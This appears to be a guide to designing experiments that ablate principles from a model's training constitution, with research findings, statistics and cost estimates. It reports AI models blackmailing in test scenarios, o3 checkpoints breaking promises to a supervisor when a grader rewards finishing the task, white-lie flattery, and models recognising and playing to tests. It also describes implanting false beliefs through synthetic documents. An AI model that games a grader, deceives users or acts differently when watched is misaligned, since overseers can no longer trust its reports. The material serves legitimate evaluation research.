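A gap between knowledge and conduct doesn't always mean that a model has a competing motive. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small maze. In three failures they examined, the model chose to walk into a wall that it correctly reported was blocking its way when asked in a separate query. It presumably had nothing to gain from walking into the wall. Since the query was separate, the model may have had the information without using it when it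 chose a move.

While Google DeepMind was developing its training documents for Gemini 3 Flash, recall improved before conduct did. To test recall, the team asked models abstract questions, such as what three important values are. A judge model scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched a trait in the source document, and the team averaged the scores. Training on documents raised this average much more than training on demonstrations alone. But the early models that did better on this test didn't reliably show the traits in conversation.

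That order emerged over the course of a project, not in one training run, and the team changed many things about the documents along the way. Still, it suggests that recall is the easier of the two to teach, which makes it a useful early check. If the A models can't say what version A recommends, the experimenter can't learn much from their conduct about whether models follow a rule they have learned.

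### Why recall and conduct can improve together

Kutasov and colleagues found the main evidence on the other side, a correlation between recall of the constitution and results on tests such as the blackmail scenario. After training on the documents, the models received only a small amount of generic chat training, so they probably didn't learn good conduct from demonstrations. The result counts against the most pessimistic view, that training on documents only teaches a model to recite.

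However, the models had trained on different amounts of text, which could have improved recall and conduct separately. The researchers didn't draw the smaller document sets at random from the larger ones, but doing so wouldn't have solved this, because the amounts would still have differed. When they gave models the same chat training and varied the size of the document set, the blackmail rate was still falling as the set reached about 350 million tokens.

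An invented example shows how this could mislead:

| Documents | Recall of the rule against white lies | Candor |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 million tokens | 40% | 65% |
| Original, 150 million tokens | 60% | 75% |
| Original, 300 million tokens | 80% | 85% |
| Rule deleted, 300 million tokens | 5% | 84% |

In the first three rows, candor rises by one point for every two points of recall, a perfect correlation. The last row shows that the rule contributed almost nothing to this rise. Something else in the documents made the models candid, perhaps just the many pages about a well-behaved AI. Only the ablation reveals this, because it changes what the model can recall while keeping the amount of text the same.

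Anthropic's constitution also doesn't directly discuss the scenarios in the blackmail test, so even a causal link between recall and blackmail wouldn't show which part of the text was responsible.

Kutasov and colleagues report that reinforcement learning made their models better at recalling facts about the constitution but didn't raise their scores on open-ended questions about alignment. They don't fully understand why.

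### Asking about "you" and asking about "Claude"

The wording of a question about endorsement can affect a model's score. Kutasov and colleagues asked the same open-ended questions in two ways, "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", and the scores differed. The gap remained when the chat training included high-quality answers in line with the constitution, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers infer that the models don't fully identify with the Claude persona.

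A question about Claude's views may only test recall, because a model can report what Claude thinks of white lies just as it can report a fictional character's opinions. The experimenter should ask both what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and count only the answer to the second question as endorsement. If models trained on different versions of the constitution differ by 60 points when asked about Claude and by 15 when asked about "you", most of the change is in what they know about a character.

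Conduct can also depend on the name the AI is given. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had another name, so an experimenter could run the quiz test once with the name from the documents in the prompt and once without it. If the effect appears only with the name, that would suggest the model follows the rule only when it is playing that character.

### How firmly a model holds what it learned

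Slocum and colleagues developed tests that go beyond asking a model whether it believes something. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit. Some tests never mentioned the claim but gave the model tasks where it was relevant, such as programming a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

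Other tests pressured the model to reject the claim it had been trained on. The researchers told it that its training had just included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the mistakes in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

In the indirect tasks, both the models trained on documents and the model given a persuasive prompt asserting the claim used most of the claims. The models differed only under pressure, when the prompted model often abandoned the claims, while the trained models usually kept them unless they were wildly implausible. Letting a trained model reason for longer made little difference.

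An experimenter can adapt these tests to white lies:

- For a practical task, the model could write guidelines for a pottery studio's chatbot. Do they allow it to praise a lopsided vase?
- For an estimate, it could work out how many of 1,000 amateur poets who consult an AI assistant will hear any criticism.
- For a debate, a second model could argue for four turns that lying to the quiz team would hurt nobody, after which the woman asks for her result.

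Slocum and colleagues studied factual beliefs, and they note that implanting values may be different. The estimate about poets measures a belief, and a model could be quite sure that AI assistants don't flatter poets and still flatter one. The debate is a better test of internalization because the model has to act at the end.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones. It classified most claims implanted through documents as true. A stricter probe, designed to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

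But the stricter probe's result doesn't prove that the model disbelieved what the synthetic documents said. Those documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference. Applying a probe to a principle would be even harder, because "white lies are wrong" isn't true or false in the way that a claim about a baking temperature is.

### Honesty, or what a grader rewards

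A model could pass all four tests and still be honest only because it expects honesty to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test for this motive, which they call reward-seeking. They trained two copies of a model on documents with opposite content. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The documents describe only what each party prefers, because a model could imitate descriptions of how AIs behave.

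The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. They did this with an early and a late checkpoint (a saved stage of training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
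|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For their tests of coding style, the researchers compare log-odds, which keep changes near 0% or 100% from looking too small. The same calculation on these rounded rates gives

$$\log\frac{0.87}{0.13}-\log\frac{0.09}{0.91}\approx 4.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.40}{0.60}-\log\frac{0.24}{0.76}\approx 0.7$$

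for the late and early checkpoints. By either measure, the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A test with falsified regulatory reports gave a similar result. Someone who saw only the 9% would have thought the late checkpoint very honest.

The two parties must have opposing preferences. When the researchers first changed the models' beliefs about one party at a time, the models inferred what the other parties wanted. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that EU law requires a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Documents about a constitution could lead to the same kind of inference, since a model that learns Anthropic wants candor may assume that Anthropic's graders reward candor.

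Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to their training of that model, which had learned its role less thoroughly than the other two. Even if they are right, the method is less well tested for users than for graders.

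In a constitution ablation, the experimenter could train two copies of each finished A model. One would learn that graders reward flattery while developers want candor, and the other would learn the reverse. If both copies tell the woman that her team came last, the model's candor probably doesn't depend on pleasing a grader. If only the copy that learned graders reward candor tells her, the model may have learned the constitution as a guide to what earns reward. Baines and colleagues cite another study that uses implanted knowledge to separate motives, *Building comparative motivation profiles with instrumental interventions* (Vella Zarb and colleagues, 2026).

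It's important to compare the two copies with each other, not with the model before this extra training. Both sets of documents made the early o3 checkpoint break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

A null result may mean only that the model didn't think of the grader's preference during the task. In early experiments, the researchers' models could state the preference when asked but often didn't bring it up while working. Changes to the training helped, but the models still rarely recalled the preference in some settings. The experimenter should therefore search the model's written reasoning for signs that it remembered the preference before concluding that it wouldn't act on it.

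### Grading without knowing the arm

The judge should receive responses from all arms in random order, without labels showing which arm each came from. An A model's response can still reveal its arm by quoting the model's rule, and a judge asked to rate honesty might then give credit for the quotation. It is safer to ask the judge whether the reply said that the team came last, because quoting the rule doesn't change the answer to that question.

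A judge that discards unclear answers can distort a comparison. Slocum and colleagues left these answers out and reported results only for questions that a model answered. On questions about events after the model's training data ended, the original model declined about 50% of the time and the trained model about 20%, so their scores covered different shares of the questions.

Suppose a model gives 60 honest answers, 20 white lies and 20 unclear replies. Its candor is 75% if the judge ignores the unclear replies, 60% if the judge counts them all as lies, and 80% if the judge counts them all as honest. If some arms produce more unclear replies than others, the experimenter should report all three numbers.

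### When a model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave as it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which stating the grader's preference in the prompt backfired. One model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that, and GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test. Partly for this reason, they put the preferences in training documents instead.

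Google DeepMind used realism checks to make its test conversations look less like tests. In each conversation, an auditor model spent five turns trying to make the tested model violate a trait, deciding before each turn whether to increase the pressure, reduce it or try something else. The team found using several turns very useful because some failures can't appear in a single turn. For example, a model that correctly tells the woman her team came last might change its answer if she says they must have beaten the vicar's table.

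In an ablation, an adaptive auditor may press a stubborn A model much harder than an agreeable B model, so the two arms would no longer face the same test. A fixed script is better for the main comparison, and the auditor can look for problems that the script misses.

The experimenter can also have a judge count how often each arm's written reasoning mentions a test, and compare conduct with and without such mentions. But test awareness may not show up in the written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A monitor of the model's activations still found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of these episodes.

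### Checking ability and untouched principles

The quiz needs a comprehension check, like the question about how much money the business plan requests. For this check, the organizer could ask the model which team came last on the same score sheet.

Baines and colleagues ran general tests of ability and also checked whether their models' preferences stayed the same when the options were reordered. A model that always picks the first option could look principled if the principled option usually came first.

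Finally, the experimenter should test principles that the edit didn't touch. These are negative controls, meaning outcomes that shouldn't change if the edit works as intended. One might be a rule against revealing a user's home address, which has little to do with white lies. If candor falls from 89% to 68% between the A and B models and protection of addresses falls from 80% to 78%, then

$$\underbrace{(89-68)}_{\text{candor}}-\underbrace{(80-78)}_{\text{privacy}} = 19 \text{ points}$$

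of the drop is specific to candor. If privacy had fallen by 18 points, the B models would probably have become worse at following the constitution in general. Like the edited principle, the control should be one that the starting model follows only some of the time.

Højmark and colleagues had a similar control in their tests of coding style. Later checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning sided more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law. When the conflict in the documents was instead between two of the others, such as users and EU law, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training. Those choices should have shifted too if the later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing the documents' content.

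## Planning the number of runs and their cost

Each edit, control and seed adds training runs, so the experimenter needs to settle the design before writing any documents. To find out what each principle in a ten-principle constitution contributes, she could delete one principle at a time, which gives ten arms. Three more arms would use the original constitution, a control document and no documents. With four seeds per arm, the 13 arms require 52 training runs.

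Deleting one principle at a time can miss principles that substitute for one another, such as a rule against white lies and a general principle of honesty. Deleting every pair of the ten principles as well would add 45 arms, and testing every subset would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arms, or 4,096 runs with four seeds. It's more practical to read the constitution for overlaps and add an arm for each of the two or three most likely pairs.

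Another option is a screening design, which statisticians use to test many factors at once. Each arm leaves out about half of the principles, and each principle appears in half of the arms. Twelve arms are enough for ten principles, and every run contributes to the estimate for every principle. But the estimates are averages over constitutions with about half their principles missing. In the earlier invented example, the rule against white lies added one point alongside the general principle of honesty and 26 points without it, so a screening design would estimate its effect at 13 or 14 points. A developer deciding whether to cut only that rule needs the one-point figure.

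### What extra seeds buy

If models trained in the same way have scores with a standard deviation of *s*, and each arm has *n* models, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two arms is the measured difference plus or minus

$$t\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With four seeds per arm, *t* is 2.45. If *s* is 8 points, the interval is about ±14 points. More seeds narrow it, but each improvement costs more than the last:

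| Seeds per arm | 95% interval | Runs for 13 arms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±34 points | 26 |
| 4 | ±14 points | 52 |
| 8 | ±9 points | 104 |
| 16 | ±6 points | 208 |

With four seeds, a 21-point drop in candor is clearly real, but a 10-point drop could easily be due to chance. One seed isn't enough to calculate a confidence interval.

The figure of 8 points is only an illustration, but some results from Dispatch, the invented shipping world, make it plausible. Baines and colleagues trained four control versions of Gemma 27B on increasing amounts of ordinary text. After ambiguous demonstrations, these models chose the Charter's crew 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time. These rates show no clear trend, and their standard deviation is about 8 points. Some of that spread may come from the different amounts of text. The same calculation for Gemma 12B gives about 5 points.

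Baines and colleagues scored 3,000 decisions per model, enough to measure one model's rate to within about two percentage points if the decisions were independent. But they trained most models only once because more runs would have taken too much time and compute. They list this as a limitation.

The experimenter can narrow the interval more cheaply than by doubling the runs in every arm. The original constitution appears in all ten comparisons, so extra seeds help most there. Giving it 12 seeds and every other arm four adds only eight runs and narrows the interval from ±14 to ±10 points. If the spread is similar in every arm, the experimenter can also estimate it from all 13 arms together. Without any extra runs, this reduces *t* from 2.45 to 2.02 and the interval to about ±11.

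It's tempting to repeat only the last stage of training, since demonstrations use few tokens. Baines and colleagues tried this with Gemma 12B, fine-tuning several copies of a model they had already trained on documents. Such copies differ only by chance in the last stage, and they all share whatever chance did to the document training. If the two stages have standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, and an arm has *m* document runs with *k* repeats of the last stage for each, the standard error of the arm's average is

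$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{mk}}$$

Suppose *σ*₁ is 6 points and *σ*₂ is 5.3, giving a combined standard deviation of 8. Four complete runs then give a standard error of 4 points. One document run with four repeats gives a standard error of 6.6, and adding more repeats cannot bring it below 6.

Making ten comparisons also increases the risk of a false positive. If none of the deletions had any effect, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The experimenter should therefore repeat any surprising result with new seeds.

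### What a training run costs

A common estimate of the arithmetic in training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to learn from it. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 41 million tokens of documents, sizes that Li and colleagues used in separate experiments. One pass takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (41 × 10⁶), or about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. An equal amount of replay data doubles this to about 4 × 10¹⁸.

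Repeated passes over the documents add to the number of training tokens. Baines and colleagues trained the model on each document four times, so 47.5 million tokens about the Charter became 190 million. Replay data brought the total to 380 million.

Later training can easily take more compute than training on the documents. Baines and colleagues used about 100 million tokens of general chat data and up to 10 million tokens of demonstrations. Adding 82 million tokens of documents and replay data brings the total to up to about 192 million tokens per run, or about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations for the 8-billion-parameter model.

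OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and is winding it down, according to its price list, so most outside researchers will have to train an open model. They can do this on Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, for example. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) gives a price of $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3-8B from July 2026. At that price, a run with documents costs about $84, and all 52 runs, including the four cheaper ones without documents, cost about $4,250. Huynh estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models, but he was writing for Beam, a cloud computing company with an interest in the comparison.

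The price of training a model isn't always proportional to the number of operations. GLM-4.5-Air has 110.5 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token, so training it takes about as many operations as training an ordinary 12-billion-parameter model. The GPUs still have to hold all the parameters in memory, though. skills.sh's *tinker training cost*, a copy of Tinker's prices from January 2026, lists $0.36 per million tokens for training a Qwen model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, almost as much as the $0.40 for Qwen3-8B.

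Evaluation is cheap by comparison. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 to grade 2,000 replies from each model would cost about $6 per model, or $312 for all 52, if the judge reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100 for each reply. Generating the replies costs extra, and Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists separate charges for processing prompts and generating text.

Reinforcement learning takes far more GPU time than training on documents. In the Python 4 experiment, Baines and colleagues ran 64 steps of about 80 minutes on eight H200 GPUs, or about 680 GPU-hours per run. Training the same 31-billion-parameter model on the experiment's documents takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 14 hours on one of these GPUs at 40% of its peak speed. An experimenter with a limited budget might use reinforcement learning only for the original constitution and one edited version.

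### When the documents cost more than the training

Documents need a separate budget, because the experimenter pays for drafts and rejected documents as well as the final text. In Dispatch, documents averaged about 1,000 tokens, and the final checks accepted 76% to 81% of them. If 80% pass, a set of 41 million tokens requires 51,250 finished documents. Suppose that every request includes 2,000 tokens of instructions and text from the constitution:

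| Step | Input tokens per document | Output tokens per document |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewrite | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Judge | 3,000 | 100 |

One set then uses about 410 million input tokens and 108 million output tokens. The next table gives the cost at standard prices from autumn 2026, from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list. The prices for the two GPT-5.6 models, which Baines and colleagues used as generators, come from Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

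| Generator | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One document set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $211 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1,896 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | $2,112 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $3,793 |

Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer, which reduces the cost of a set of documents to $47 with Haiku and $948 with Sonnet. Four training runs of the 8-billion-parameter model cost about $340, so the documents for an arm cost much less than its training if Haiku writes them and almost three times as much if Sonnet does. Four runs of a 32-billion-parameter model cost about $1,130 at Tinker's January price of $1.47 per million tokens, which is slightly more than the documents from Sonnet.

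Using different models for different steps also saves money. If Haiku drafts and judges the documents and Sonnet only rewrites them, a set costs about $440 at batch prices. This fits Google DeepMind's advice to reserve the best model for rewriting.

Including all of a 20,000-token constitution in every request would add about 3 billion input tokens, or $6,150 at Sonnet's standard price. Anthropic charges a twentieth of that price for text that Sonnet has recently processed, so the extra cost falls to about $310 if nearly every request can reuse the constitution from an earlier one.

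### Replacing only the affected documents

The 13-arm design needs 12 sets of documents, because one arm uses none. Generating all 12 from scratch with Sonnet would cost about $11,400 at batch prices. But the deletion arms can reuse many of the original documents. Deleting the rule against white lies, for example, doesn't affect a document about privacy. If each deletion affects a fifth of the documents, the experimenter can generate full sets for the original and the control, then replace a fifth of the original set for each of the ten deletions. That is equivalent to generating four full sets, which would cost about $3,800.

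This requires her to record which principle each document is about. In Dispatch, Baines and colleagues did so by assigning every document a topic and labeling whether it included a worked example. They also made each small set the first part of the next larger one, so they could test several amounts of text without generating a new set for each.

Reusing documents also makes the arms more alike in everything except the edit. But a reused document about privacy may still mention white lies, especially if the generator had the whole constitution in its prompt. In Dispatch, the generator always received the full Charter, even when a document was supposed to focus on one clause. The experimenter should therefore check the reused documents as well as the new ones. Haiku could read all 41,000 documents for about $4.

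### Cheaper runs and what they lose

Halving a model's size halves the computation, but a small model may not respond to the text at all, as happened with Gemma 4B in Dispatch. Baines and colleagues trained it on 1, 5 or 50 million tokens of documents, and after ambiguous demonstrations it chose the Charter's crew 9% to 12% of the time in every arm. The model could apply the Charter, since it did so at least 94% of the time when all the demonstrations followed the Charter.

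One of their results is less negative. When 2% of the demonstrations favored the Charter, the Gemma 4B model trained on 50 million tokens of Charter documents chose the Charter's crew 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the control. This was a single run, but the model may have learned something from the documents that the ambiguous demonstrations failed to bring out. Lowet and Kurzeja found large effects in another 4-billion-parameter model, so there's no fixed size below which the method fails. Adding an invented rule, like the one about rivers, would help show whether the chosen model is too small.

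Using fewer tokens saves money on both generation and training. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the Charter arm chose the Charter's crew than the Coin arm did after ambiguous demonstrations. The token counts include repeated passes but not replay data.

| Document tokens | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | −6 | | |
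| 5 million | 1 | 15 | 14 | |
| About 20 million | | 29 | 16 | 66 |
| 50 million | 3 | 53 | 39 | |
| 190 million | | | 63 | 85 |

Training Gemma 12B on 5 million tokens instead of 50 million would produce less than a third of the effect. GLM-4.5-Air showed most of its effect at 20 million tokens, although Baines and colleagues trained that version with a slightly different recipe.

Training adapters instead of the model's own weights removes only about a third of the arithmetic, because the model still has to process every token. Adapters mainly save memory, which lets a researcher train on fewer or cheaper GPUs. Lowet and Kurzeja used very small adapters, attached to only one type of matrix in each layer. Adapters this small may not learn everything that full training would teach. The effects of their adapters were somewhat smaller and less consistent in three other model families, and the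 adapters also made the main model worse at coding.

Grafting avoids repeating the chat training for every run. As Baines and colleagues did before their reinforcement learning in Dispatch, the experimenter adds the change in weights from the documents to a finished chat model:

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{\text{chat}} + (W_{\text{documents}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

In the 52-run budget, using a graft removes 100 million of the 192 million tokens in a typical run and saves about $2,300. It can also make the experiment more realistic, because a public chat model has usually had far more training than a researcher could afford to repeat. But a graft can't show whether the chat training would have strengthened or erased the effect of the documents.

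Lowet and Kurzeja also transferred their adapters to a chat model, and found that training on that model directly wasn't consistently better. In Dispatch, the Charter documents raised Charter choices by 20 points in the grafted Gemma 4 26B and by 32 points, from 43% in the control to 75%, in Gemma 3 27B, which Baines and colleagues trained in the usual order on the same number of Charter tokens. Grafting may not have caused this gap, because the two models come from different generations and had very different chat training. It would be sensible to train one pair of arms both ways before grafting the rest. Baines and colleagues set up a similar comparison on Gemma 12B, using the same documents and demonstrations for both methods.

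### Three designs

These designs use the same assumptions as the budget above: 41 million tokens per document set, Sonnet at batch prices, and a standard deviation of 8 points. The large design uses Tinker's January price for a 32-billion-parameter model.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | Original, one reversed rule, control document | The 13 arms above | The 13 arms, one paraphrased rule, three reversals and three paired deletions |
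| Model size | 8 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
| Seeds per arm | 4 | 4, and 12 for the original | 8 |
| Runs | 12 | 60 | 160 |
| 95% interval for an edit | ±14 points | ±10 points | ±9 points |
| Documents | $2,100 | $3,800 | $5,700 |
| Training | $1,000 | $4,900 | $44,200 |
| Grading | $70 | $360 | $960 |
| Total | about $3,200 | about $9,100 | about $51,000 |

None of these totals includes salaries, failed attempts or reinforcement learning. The small design uses a reversal because reversing a rule should usually change behavior more than deleting it, so an interval of ±14 points may be narrow enough to detect the effect. If even the reversal makes no difference, ten deletions on the same model will probably make none either, and the money would be better spent on more documents or a larger model.
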